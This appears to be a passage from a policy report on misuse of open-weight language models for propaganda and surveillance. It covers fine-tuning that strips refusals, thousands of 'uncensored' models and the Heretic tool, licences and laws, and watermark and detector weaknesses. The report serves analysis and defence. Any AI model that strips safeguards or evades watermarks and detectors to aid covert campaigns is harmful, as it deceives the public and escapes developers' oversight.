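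METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the methods under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine, but METR's table lists eight as implemented, including five of the six that METR considered most urgent. The remaining urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for what counts as High risk. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't disclose them. Outsiders therefore can't check the published scores against the standard OpenAI used.

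OpenAI's gpt-oss model card lists three categories of severe risk that the company tracks: biological and chemical capability, cyber capability, and AI self-improvement. The retraining experiments covered only the first two. They did not test persuasion, disinformation or surveillance, so they provide no evidence about how much more persuasive someone could make gpt-oss.

### Narrow knowledge and general skills

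The most direct evidence on whether these defences would work against influence operations comes from experiments on toxic language. Two earlier teams filtered toxic and other harmful text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested one team's models further and found that filtering didn't consistently make them harder to retrain either.

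O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on what a developer is trying to remove. Dangerous scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. A tendency, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests, doesn't depend on precise knowledge, so a model can acquire it without having read particular documents. They call this explanation speculation, and it comes from comparing experiments that differed in several other ways.

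Persuading, rewriting and summarising are general skills that no separate body of text teaches. Applying the argument to them is an inference, but a strong one. A filter can exclude dangerous biology by removing 8% of documents, but excluding argument and paraphrase would mean removing newspaper columns, court judgments, advertisements, product reviews and most online discussion.

TAR has a related problem, because its training needs one set of material on which the model should fail and another on which it should succeed. For biosecurity these can be virology papers and everything else, but there is no such division for summarising.

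TamperTest multiplies safety by capability, which creates a conflict when the same skill counts as both the danger and the benefit. If a model's accuracy at summarising is x, its safety is 1 − x and its capability is x, so its score is x(1 − x). The highest possible score is 0.25, when the model gets half its summaries right, and better tamper resistance would not raise that limit. With biosecurity, a model could guess on the dangerous questions and get 90% on the general ones, for a score of 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68.

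Refusals could in principle prevent misuse of a general skill, because they depend on the purpose of a request. But they protect only when the model actually refuses. In the tests described earlier, most models rarely refused to write election disinformation, and small open models playing political personas never refused in more than 11,000 replies. An operator therefore has no refusals to remove for much of this work, as with gpt-oss in the hacking tests. Refusals matter more when a request openly states a harmful aim, and CopyCop's operators apparently thought it worth using altered models.

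Some ways of making a model more persuasive do not change its weights, so a safeguard that protects the weights would not stop them. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, used a reward model to choose among replies that another model had written.

Filtering personal information out of the training data could plausibly hinder one part of surveillance, by weakening a model's ability to name the author of an anonymous text from memory. But web search would restore much of that ability, just as supplying a scientific paper restores a filtered model's ability to answer biology questions. Filtering also wouldn't stop a model from summarising posts that an agency has already collected.

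The political slant in some Chinese models is a reason to doubt that only narrow knowledge can survive retraining. After Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to remove censorship, the model's answers in Chinese hardly changed. But this retraining wasn't a thorough attack, and the slant might not have survived one. Explaining why it lasted in Chinese might help researchers learn how to make other tendencies durable.

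### Whether raising the cost still helps

Defenders of this research can reply that a safeguard may be worth having even if it can be broken. Casper and colleagues argue that practical defences can at best make harmful tampering sufficiently difficult. Qi and colleagues accept that even the defences they broke may make tampering harder for some attackers.

Hossain and colleagues also tried a deliberately weakened attack and adjusted two defences to resist it. One of them, Booster, cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3 8B after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but cut that of a version of Llama 3 only from 0.56 to 0.41. Neither defence helped much against the full-strength attack. Such defences might therefore stop a casual user, but probably not a persistent one.

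Built-in safeguards can also protect honest users, because fine-tuning a model for an ordinary purpose can unintentionally weaken its refusals. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, harmless fine-tuning left one defended version of Llama 3 8B with an average harmfulness of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. A company that adapts an open model for customer service would benefit from the defence even if a propagandist could still get around it.

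For dangerous biology, the main obstacle to tampering may be data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands more. But the attacker also needs good training data. Creating the WMDP questions and related datasets cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle the data would be, and note that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

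That obstacle is probably much smaller for propaganda, because examples are easy to find and writing more takes no scientific training. Data on what changes people's minds is harder to get, as the persuasion experiments showed, but that difficulty exists whether or not the developer adds a safeguard.

The earlier cost model gives a rough idea of the effect of a higher price. If a safeguard added $10,000 to the cost of preparing an open model, the self-hosted total for the illustrative batch of 100,000 posts would rise from $10,700 to $20,700. This is still less than the $36,500 for human writers, but about twice the $10,300 for a lightly monitored hosted model. A small operator might then choose the hosted service, where the provider has a chance of catching it. In a campaign of ten million posts, the same $10,000 would add a tenth of a cent per post and would hardly affect the decision.

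Even the small operator could avoid this cost by choosing a suitable model without the safeguard, such as one of the older models already in circulation. And only one person has to pay to alter a given model. Once that person uploads the result, everyone else can download it.

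## Altered models in circulation, and what licences and laws reach

People who want an open-weight model that does not refuse requests seldom need to alter one themselves, because thousands of altered models are free to download. Some licences forbid using a model for disinformation or surveillance, and some laws restrict parts of these activities. Such licences and laws are hard to enforce against someone who is anonymous or works for a foreign government.

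### How many altered models there are

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered". By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories, most of them holding a single model, from 1,303 accounts. Growth was fastest in the second half of 2024 and had slowed by the end of the survey, which Sokhansanj suggests was because developers were releasing fewer notable new models to alter.

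Growth then picked up again. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) estimates that the number of newly altered models published each month rose from about 89 before November 2025 to about 338 afterwards. It links much of the increase to Heretic, a free program that automates the removal of refusals. The process can take a few minutes, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

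Other counts by researchers and journalists appear in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

| Source | Date of count | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories found by keyword | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | 2025 | Models found by machine learning from a small set of examples | About 11,000 |
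| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Newly altered models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Compressed copies of altered models | 8,164 |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Models altered by one popular method | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged with any of three common terms | Over 6,500 |

These figures don't form a trend, because each count used a different definition. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which can describe a model that still refuses harmful requests, and the search missed altered models whose names didn't indicate the alteration. 10a Labs discarded 30% of its search results as irrelevant, but it used GPT-5 to sort them and no person checked its work.

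Altered models are a small share of all the models that people build on open weights. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that Alibaba's Qwen family alone had more than 100,000 derivatives by March 2026. 10a Labs' percentages imply that about 3,800 of the repositories it counted at around the same date were based on Qwen, or less than 4% of that total. Most of the other derivatives are probably ordinary adaptations. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, chose Qwen for its main language model, according to Meinhardt and colleagues.

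### What downloads and tests show

The 8,608 repositories Sokhansanj counted had at least 43.1 million downloads in total. No figure was available for about a tenth of the repositories. One ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads. The most common size among the altered models was about 8 billion parameters, and a model that size fits on a good gaming graphics card. The models CopyCop is suspected of using are also about that size.

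Download counts don't measure how many people use altered models. Someone who runs a model on rented machines may download it again each time, while someone else may download it once and share it with a whole office. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user, and the counts don't distinguish researchers testing safeguards from propagandists.

Sokhansanj also tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 unsafe prompts, including requests for phishing messages, fake news and a scoring system that punishes critics of the government. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0% of the prompts and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. (10a Labs quotes 74.1% for the altered models, from an earlier version of the paper.) Model size made no consistent difference, and only about 3% of the altered models' answers were errors or nonsense.

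The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of alteration, because most of the altered models had no unaltered original in the test and Sokhansanj favoured large and recent models over a random sample. One unaltered model, a small one that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, complied with 39% of the prompts. Without it, the unaltered average would have been about 14%. Still, the choice of models can't easily explain a gap of 60 points. More recent evidence also suggests that alteration increases compliance. Stokel-Walker reports that when Anthropic removed the safety restrictions from GLM-5.3, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

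Even before they were altered, the models refused disinformation requests less often, complying with 30% of Sokhansanj's prompts on misinformation in the EU but with almost none of the requests for harmful instructions. The 30% is a rough figure because it comes from only two prompts, but it fits the earlier finding that most models rarely refused to write election disinformation.

10a Labs searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an altered model. Chatbots were the largest group (37%), followed by cybersecurity tools and document processing (16% each). GPT-5 classified a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious, mostly because of purposes such as hacking and fraud. Propaganda and surveillance were not among the main categories, but people running covert operations have little reason to publish their code.

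Some companies sell access to altered models, so operators don't have to host one themselves. Venice.ai commissioned an altered model from a well-known producer and offers it through a hosted service. Volunteers then repackaged the same model in 73 versions for people to run themselves.

### What repositories remove

Hugging Face's rules depend largely on what a model is for. Stokel-Walker reports that they prohibit models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* quotes a separate rule against intentionally deceptive content, including disinformation. A model that never refuses isn't necessarily designed for any of these purposes, so the rules don't clearly ban altered models.

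In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 that its developer had marketed for offensive hacking. The same developer still offered another in November, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Hugging Face did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed one model and left others with similar descriptions. If it removed the model because of the marketing, a developer could avoid removal by choosing a blander name.

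Removing a model also has a limited effect once other people have copied it. 10a Labs found that each newly altered model led to an average of 2.4 compressed copies, usually from different accounts. Hugging Face has since removed an account that had published 936 of these copies, but other people's versions of the same models remain available. Similarly, 404 Media reports that when the website Civitai banned image models that depicted real people, its users organised to save them and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face.

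Repositories would have more influence if they acted against the busiest distributors. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies in 10a Labs' data, and five accounts received 61% of the downloads in Sokhansanj's. Removing those accounts would make altered models harder to find and less convenient to use, which might deter casual users. It would also remove a lot of legitimate material, since one of the three accounts had published more than 26,000 models and only 6% of them were altered. An organised operator could still alter a model privately with an automated tool such as Heretic. Its developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told NPR he was working to keep the tool available even if repositories take altered models down.

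### Licences and who could enforce them

A model's licence can forbid uses that its developer can no longer prevent. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* bans disinformation, fake online engagement and passing off the model's output as human. It also bans espionage and collecting sensitive personal information without legally required consent. SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide* lists surveillance among that earlier model's forbidden uses. Many of the strongest open models have no such rules.

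| Model | Licence | Rules against disinformation or surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Meta's own | Yes |
| Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | No |
| GLM-4.5 | MIT | No |
| Kimi K2 | Modified MIT | No, but very large commercial users must credit the model |

Meinhardt and colleagues describe how Chinese developers have moved towards these permissive licences. DeepSeek's original licence for V3, from December 2024, banned the spread of false information intended to harm others. The company released R1 a month later under the MIT licence, which has no such ban.

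CopyCop and the developers of the Qianyue monitoring tool probably broke Meta's rules, if investigators are right about what they did and which models they used. Meta could end their licences, demand that they delete the model and sue them if they didn't. To enforce the licence, it would have to identify the users, show that they had used Llama and find a court whose orders they would obey. Even after a long investigation, Recorded Future rated its identification of CopyCop's Llama model only as "likely". A Californian judgment would also have little effect on an operation in Moscow that Russian military intelligence reportedly funds.

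Researchers, some with ties to China's military, built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on one of Meta's Llama models. GZERO Media's *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* notes that Meta's policy prohibits military use. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it couldn't take the model back.

There is one reported case of Meta enforcing its licence against people who alter models. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* reports that a Meta representative served the project with a legal notice, and Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* says the project then removed its Llama-based models. Both are thin secondary accounts that don't fully explain Meta's legal claims. One possible basis for the claims is the rule against removing safety measures in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025). Alibaba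 couldn't make the same complaint about Qwen3, whose licence allows any modification.

The Heretic case suggests that a licence can influence people who work in public and want to stay within the law. It is much weaker evidence that a licence can stop a covert operator. It is hard to tell how often developers enforce their rules. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that only three of ten leading developers disclosed in 2023 how they enforced them.

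A longer paper with the same title points out that many developers use their policies as a guide to what a model should refuse. Refusal training is therefore the only means of enforcing a licence that doesn't require the developer to find violators, and altered models lack that training.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems that people build with them. A model's developer normally has to prepare technical documentation, explain the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the weights are public and the licence is free and open, only the copyright policy and the summary are compulsory. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence that limits user numbers doesn't qualify. Llama's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users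 to ask for permission, so Meta probably can't use the exemption.

The exemption also doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must test them for dangers, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public. A common rule of thumb gives a rough idea of which models this covers:

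training calculations ≈ 6 × active parameters × words or word pieces in the training data

Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion word pieces. That comes to 7.2 × 10²³ calculations, about one-fourteenth of the threshold. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 104 billion active parameters, would cross the threshold if trained on about 16 trillion word pieces. Luong lists 36 trillion for one of Alibaba's 2025 models, so the leading Chinese models are probably covered. But CopyCop and the Qianyue code appear to have used 8-billion-parameter Llama models, which are far too small to reach the threshold.

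People who alter a model rarely take on a developer's duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they do so only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Llama 3 8B, that would mean training on another 5 trillion tokens, and removing the model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

Since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The system must also impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made. The ban applies to systems built on open models too. It could cover a network of fake personas that tricks people into missing an election, but probably not a chatbot that argues openly for a policy. It would be hard to prove that a real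 campaign changed people's choices, because investigators usually have no control group.

The Act lists systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, along with some systems that police use to profile people. The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest. The duties are designed for suppliers who want to sell a lawful product, and a covert operator is unlikely to register a propaganda system.

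The Act bans using profiling alone to predict that a person will commit a crime, and scraping images indiscriminately to build face-recognition databases. It doesn't specifically ban summarising a person's public posts, although EU data protection law restricts this. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security, where much political surveillance takes place.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, addresses persuasion more directly. Developers can choose to follow it to show that they are meeting their duties for models with systemic risk. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Code defines it as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.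 Mass surveillance isn't one of the four, though signatories must also consider other risks to fundamental rights.

Signatories must make their safeguards robust enough for the way they release a model, including against fine-tuning. Nobody has demonstrated a safeguard that would limit a model's use for persuasion after it has been downloaded. A signatory that judged its model too manipulative might therefore have to keep the weights private. But each company decides how much risk is too much, Meta declined to sign, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

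### American state laws and federal bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about 140 times as many as Llama 3 8B needed. A risk is catastrophic under the law only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also take one of a few listed forms, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Disinformation and surveillance are not on the list, and the law doesn't prohibit publishing weights.

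New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach. New York will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws may produce useful information about the largest models, but they are not designed to prevent propaganda or political surveillance.

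Congress is considering three broader proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models. How far they applied to disinformation would depend on what the regulator counted as dangerous. The MONITOR Act could matter most for open weights because it would require approval before release, when it is still possible to stop a model from spreading. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, which doesn't obviously cover propaganda that a user deliberately requests.

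Any American law would also have to comply with the Constitution, which protects political speech, including much that is false. A US approval system could not stop Moonshot from publishing weights in Beijing, although it might make American companies reluctant to host or use them.

Sanctions have reached CopyCop's backers more directly than AI laws have. The US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise on 31 December 2024, and the EU sanctioned Dougan in December 2025. Sanctions can freeze assets and restrict travel without proof of which model wrote an article. But the American sanctions didn't stop CopyCop, which set up about 300 websites in the following nine months.

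### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

Developers also have their own rules about which dangers to assess before a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, originally tracked persuasion as a risk, and a high enough rating could block a model's release. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion because OpenAI decided it didn't meet the criteria for risks it now tracks. These criteria include that the harm could be extremely severe, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and either sudden or irreversible.

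OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its guidelines for model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. This approach is reasonable for ChatGPT, where OpenAI has already caught many influence operations.

The approach doesn't work for a model people can download. Four months after changing the framework, OpenAI released gpt-oss under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, with a short usage policy in which it mainly asks people to obey the law. The ban on campaigning doesn't apply to self-hosted copies, and OpenAI can't investigate their use. The only remaining safeguard is the training based on the behaviour guidelines, and fine-tuning can remove that training. When OpenAI tested retrained versions of gpt-oss, it left out persuasion, which it no longer tracked as a risk.

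By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The framework covers models that could systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and so cause severe harm. Few of the documented influence operations would come near that level, so even a company that tracks manipulation could release a model good enough for routine propaganda.

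### The dispute over restricting release

Supporters of restrictions can argue that release is the last moment when a developer or government has real control. Restrictions can be temporary. During a staged release, a developer could test how persuasive the model becomes after retraining and publish the weights only if the results are acceptable.

Opponents reply that restrictions would hurt legitimate users without affecting the main suppliers. Luong describes openness as a central part of China's AI strategy, so American restrictions could push more people towards Chinese models, some of which have the political slant described earlier. In 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights but not to restrict the weights yet, because the evidence was insufficient.

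Weidmann objects that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will be able to lock in their position permanently. This argument is stronger for surveillance than for disinformation. A security agency can obtain a capable model whatever the rules are, while the people it watches may depend on free software to see what their own posts reveal. But the argument supports access to open models more than it supports removing every refusal, since a journalist can check a text for identifying details with an ordinary model.

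Companies on both sides of the debate also have a commercial interest in the rules they favour. Meta announced a return to open-weight releases in August 2026. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) describes an accompanying essay in which Mark Zuckerberg contrasts Meta's approach with that of OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models.

For disinformation and surveillance alone, the case for restricting new releases is weak. The models in the best-documented cases were small and are already in circulation, and a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover thousands of harmless projects. The case is stronger for biology and hacking, where a new model might offer help that older ones can't. It would become stronger for persuasion if a developer found that retraining made a new model far better than existing ones at changing people's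 minds outside the laboratory. Neither the state laws nor OpenAI's framework requires anyone to test for this before publishing the weights.

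## Detection, watermarks and takedowns

Defenders who cannot control a downloaded model can still look for signs that a machine wrote a text, or act against the people who publish it. A watermark works only if whoever runs the model leaves it in place, but a platform can remove a fake account without the operator's cooperation and without knowing which model wrote the posts.

### How a text watermark works

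A text watermark is a pattern in word choice that readers don't notice but a computer can find. In a widely used design, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, software uses the preceding tokens and a secret key to put part of the model's vocabulary on a "green list" before the model picks each token. The software then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Anyone with the key can later reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens in a text.

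If half the vocabulary is green at each step, a person who has never seen the lists will use green tokens about half the time. The table shows the effect of a watermark that raises that share to 70%.

| Length in tokens | Green tokens expected by chance | Green tokens with the watermark | Chance that unmarked text has as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 21 | 1 in 47 |
| 100 | 50 | 70 | 1 in 25,000 |
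| 200 | 100 | 140 | 1 in 130 million |

The evidence from a watermark is very strong at 200 tokens but weak at 30, about the length of a short comment. The EU's code of practice on marking AI content requires watermarks only on text longer than 200 tokens. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) estimates that this is roughly 150 words, so many social media posts are too short to require a watermark.

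Hosted providers have begun to adopt watermarking. Uuk reports that Anthropic will watermark text from future Claude models, and that other developers who signed the code will add their own watermarks. Anthropic's watermark carries no information about the user or the conversation, so it could show that Claude probably helped write a post but not whose account it came from.

Software separate from the model's weights adds this kind of watermark while the model is running. On a hosted service, the provider controls that software, but someone who downloads the model chooses their own and can leave the watermark out.

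### Watermarks built into the weights

Researchers have tried to change a model's weights so that it produces watermarked text whatever software runs it. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested the existing methods and concluded that none was durable against common changes to open models, such as fine-tuning or merging two models.

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, made some progress. They altered only the model's last layer, which turns its internal calculations into a probability for each token. The change favours one of several green lists depending on the meaning of the text so far. A paraphrase has a similar meaning, so it should tend to keep the same lists in play. To check a text, the developer compares the marked model with the unmarked original:

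score = average over all tokens of log(probability in the marked model ÷ probability in the original)

A token that is twice as likely in the marked model adds to the score, and one that is half as likely subtracts the same amount. Marked text should therefore score higher than human text.

Bakshi and colleagues compared this method with three earlier ones on Llama 2 7B, using passages of 200 tokens. The table shows the percentage of watermarked texts each method detected with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts. The last two columns show results after ordinary fine-tuning to follow instructions.

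| Method | After paraphrasing | Fine-tuned model, news text | Fine-tuned model, answers to instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 90.7 | 100 | 69.9 |
| Unremovable | 72.4 | 96.5 | 70.7 |
| KGW Distilled | 60.2 | 95.2 | 9.0 |
| GaussMark | 55.0 | 77.5 | 30.1 |

The last column is probably the most relevant to an influence operation, because operators usually give a model instructions. The mark also survived compression, which is important because so many people use compressed copies. Deliberate fine-tuning on about 60 million tokens of web text weakened all four marks, although OpenStamp's lasted best. In another test, Bakshi and colleagues wiped the last layer to remove the mark, then retrained that layer on 800 million tokens, but the model's text was still far worse than before.

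Other methods have had mixed results. *MarkTune* (2025) improves GaussMark through further training and reports strong resistance to editing and to attacks on the weights. *OpenMarkX* (2025) describes a watermark trained against simulated attempts to erase it. Its detector found 70% of marked texts after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37% after 1,500 steps, compared with 48% and 23% for the best competing methods. These figures are for a 5% false-alarm rate and would be lower at the 1% rate in the table.

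OpenStamp also can't protect any model whose original weights are already public. The developer has to keep the unmarked version secret, because anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other and find the mark. Llama 3, Qwen3 and every other model already released will therefore stay unmarked, and operators can keep using them.

### Detecting text without a watermark

Detectors for text without a watermark look for other traces of machine writing. Icard and colleagues review three kinds and find a weakness in each. The first learns from labelled examples of human and machine writing. It does well on familiar material but transfers poorly to other models, subjects and languages. The second measures how predictable a text is to a reference model, since models tend to choose likelier words than people do. Its scores depend on which reference model is used. The third makes small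 changes to the text and checks whether they make it less probable, and it becomes less accurate when someone has edited the text.

An influence operation could present all of these difficulties at once. CopyCop, for example, used altered models to publish in French, Turkish and Swahili. A detector trained on English essays by ChatGPT might do much worse on that material, and its score on text like its training data wouldn't show how much worse.

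Early detectors were unreliable. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that caught only 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. The company warned that it was very unreliable below 1,000 characters, recommended it only for English, and withdrew it six months after release. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the essays as machine-written. Simple vocabulary makes a text more predictable, and some detectors use predictability as a sign of machine writing.

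The best commercial detectors have improved greatly. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), the economists Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and one open-source detector on texts of various lengths and kinds. The best, Pangram, had error rates near zero, even on passages of 50 words or fewer, and was the only one to keep false alarms to 0.5% without missing much machine text. This is good evidence that detectors can now work on short texts, but weaker evidence that they work when a fine-tuned model writes in a less common language and its operator can test drafts against the detector before posting.

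The EU's drafters were more cautious about such "forensic" detection. In *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) judged it not yet mature enough to meet the AI Act's standards. They made it optional and allowed companies to restrict the results to verified experts.

### False accusations in a million posts

A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate will wrongly flag 10,000 of every million human-written posts it checks. As with false matches in deanonymisation, the share of flags that are correct depends on how rare machine-written posts are. The table assumes that the detector catches 90% of them.

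| False-alarm rate | Human posts wrongly flagged | Flags that are right, with 10,000 machine posts | Flags that are right, with 1,000 machine posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 47% | 8% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 64% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99% | 90% |

If a platform had 1,000 machine-written posts among a million human ones, and deleted everything the detector flagged at a 1% false positive rate, it would remove 11 human posts for each machine-written one.

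Judging whole accounts rather than single posts reduces false positives. Suppose the million human posts come from 50,000 people who wrote 20 each, and the platform investigates an account only if the detector flags at least five of its posts. If the detector's errors were independent, the platform would probably not investigate any innocent people. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because someone whose English is simple and formal might trigger the detector repeatedly. The remaining errors would fall mostly on such people.

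Even when a detector correctly identifies text as AI-written, that doesn't prove deception. More than a billion people use AI, and many use it to correct their grammar or translate their opinions. A detector would flag both an honest post that a campaigner drafted with ChatGPT and a false one that a propagandist drafted the same way. A positive result is therefore a reason to look more closely at an account, but not enough to justify a ban.

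### Duties to mark AI text in the EU and China

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output in a machine-readable way. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) attributes the later date to an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which the European Parliament approved in June. Companies that break the marking rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Uuk notes that the amendment also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which now begin in December 2027 or August 2028.

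An open licence doesn't exempt an AI system from these duties, but a model on its own isn't a system. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), Article 50 doesn't cover providers who release only a model, although the Commission encourages them to build in marking. If Moonshot offers a chatbot in Europe, the chatbot's text must be marked, but the Kimi weights on Hugging Face don't have to produce marked text. For models with systemic risk, marking may be one of the measures developers take to reduce that risk.

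An early draft of the code of practice suggested that developers of open-weight models should train marks into the weights, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. The final version, by Bontcheva and colleagues, only encourages developers to watermark at the model level. Companies that sign the code must normally forbid users from removing markings in a file's metadata, but for open-source releases a note in the documentation is enough.

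The code is a voluntary way to meet a binding legal duty. The European Commission (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the part for providers by the end of July. Its list of signatories does not include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, which can still comply in other ways.

People who publish AI text to inform the public about matters such as politics or health have a separate duty to label it visibly, unless a person has reviewed its substance and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A spelling check doesn't count as review, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The duty also covers publishers outside the EU who direct their content at people inside it, so in principle CopyCop should label the articles on its fake French news sites.

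China's rules took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must add a visible label to AI content and a hidden one to the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users about content they suspect is AI-generated, and people who post AI content must declare it. The rules encourage watermarks but do not require them, which matters for text because the metadata is lost when somebody copies a paragraph into a post. The rules cover services for the public in China, so they offer little protection against an operator who runs a downloaded model privately and posts abroad.

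Covert operators are the least likely to obey any of these rules. CopyCop's sites work only if readers think journalists wrote the articles, and a label would reveal the deception. Fines for failing to label would be as hard to enforce against these operators as a model's licence.

Marking may still help with everyone else. If most legitimate AI text carries a mark, teachers and editors can check for it instead of guessing. Operators who stay with hosted models will also produce marked text unless they paraphrase it. But people may come to treat a missing mark as proof that a human wrote the text, which would make unmarked propaganda look more trustworthy than it does now.

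### Finding coordinated accounts

Platforms can look for coordination whether people or machines write the posts. Investigators might link any two accounts that repeatedly share the same web address within a minute of each other, then look for clusters of linked accounts. Shared phone numbers, payment details and internet connections also link accounts.

Investigators need several kinds of evidence before they treat a cluster of accounts as an operation, because unrelated accounts can post the same links at the same time by coincidence. If two unrelated accounts have a 1 in 100 chance of posting the same link within the same minute on any given day, the chance of their doing so five days in a row is 1 in 10 billion. But a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so around 50 unrelated pairs would still match. Real coincidences are more common than this, because supporters of the same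 party follow the same news.

Language models remove some of this evidence by wording each post differently, and a program can spread the posts over several days. Olejnik and colleagues argue that detecting individual posts is no longer enough, because the useful signals lie in how accounts divide up roles, move a story from one source to another and adapt to the response. In "cyborg propaganda", which they also warn about, real people publish AI text that a campaign has written centrally, so a platform can't ban them for being fake.

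Outsiders often can't test these methods properly. Olejnik and colleagues point out that platforms restrict researchers' access to data, and that coordination may become clear only after a campaign has ended. The platforms see much more, but even they can't say what share of operations they catch.

### How fast networks rebuild

Operators can cheaply replace websites and accounts that are taken down. At the average American price for phone verification, $0.26, verifying 1,000 new accounts would cost $260. A web address costs around ten dollars a year, so CopyCop could have registered all of its roughly 300 sites in 2025 for about $3,000. It set them up over nine months, at an average of about 33 a month, so authorities removing 20 a month would have fallen behind.

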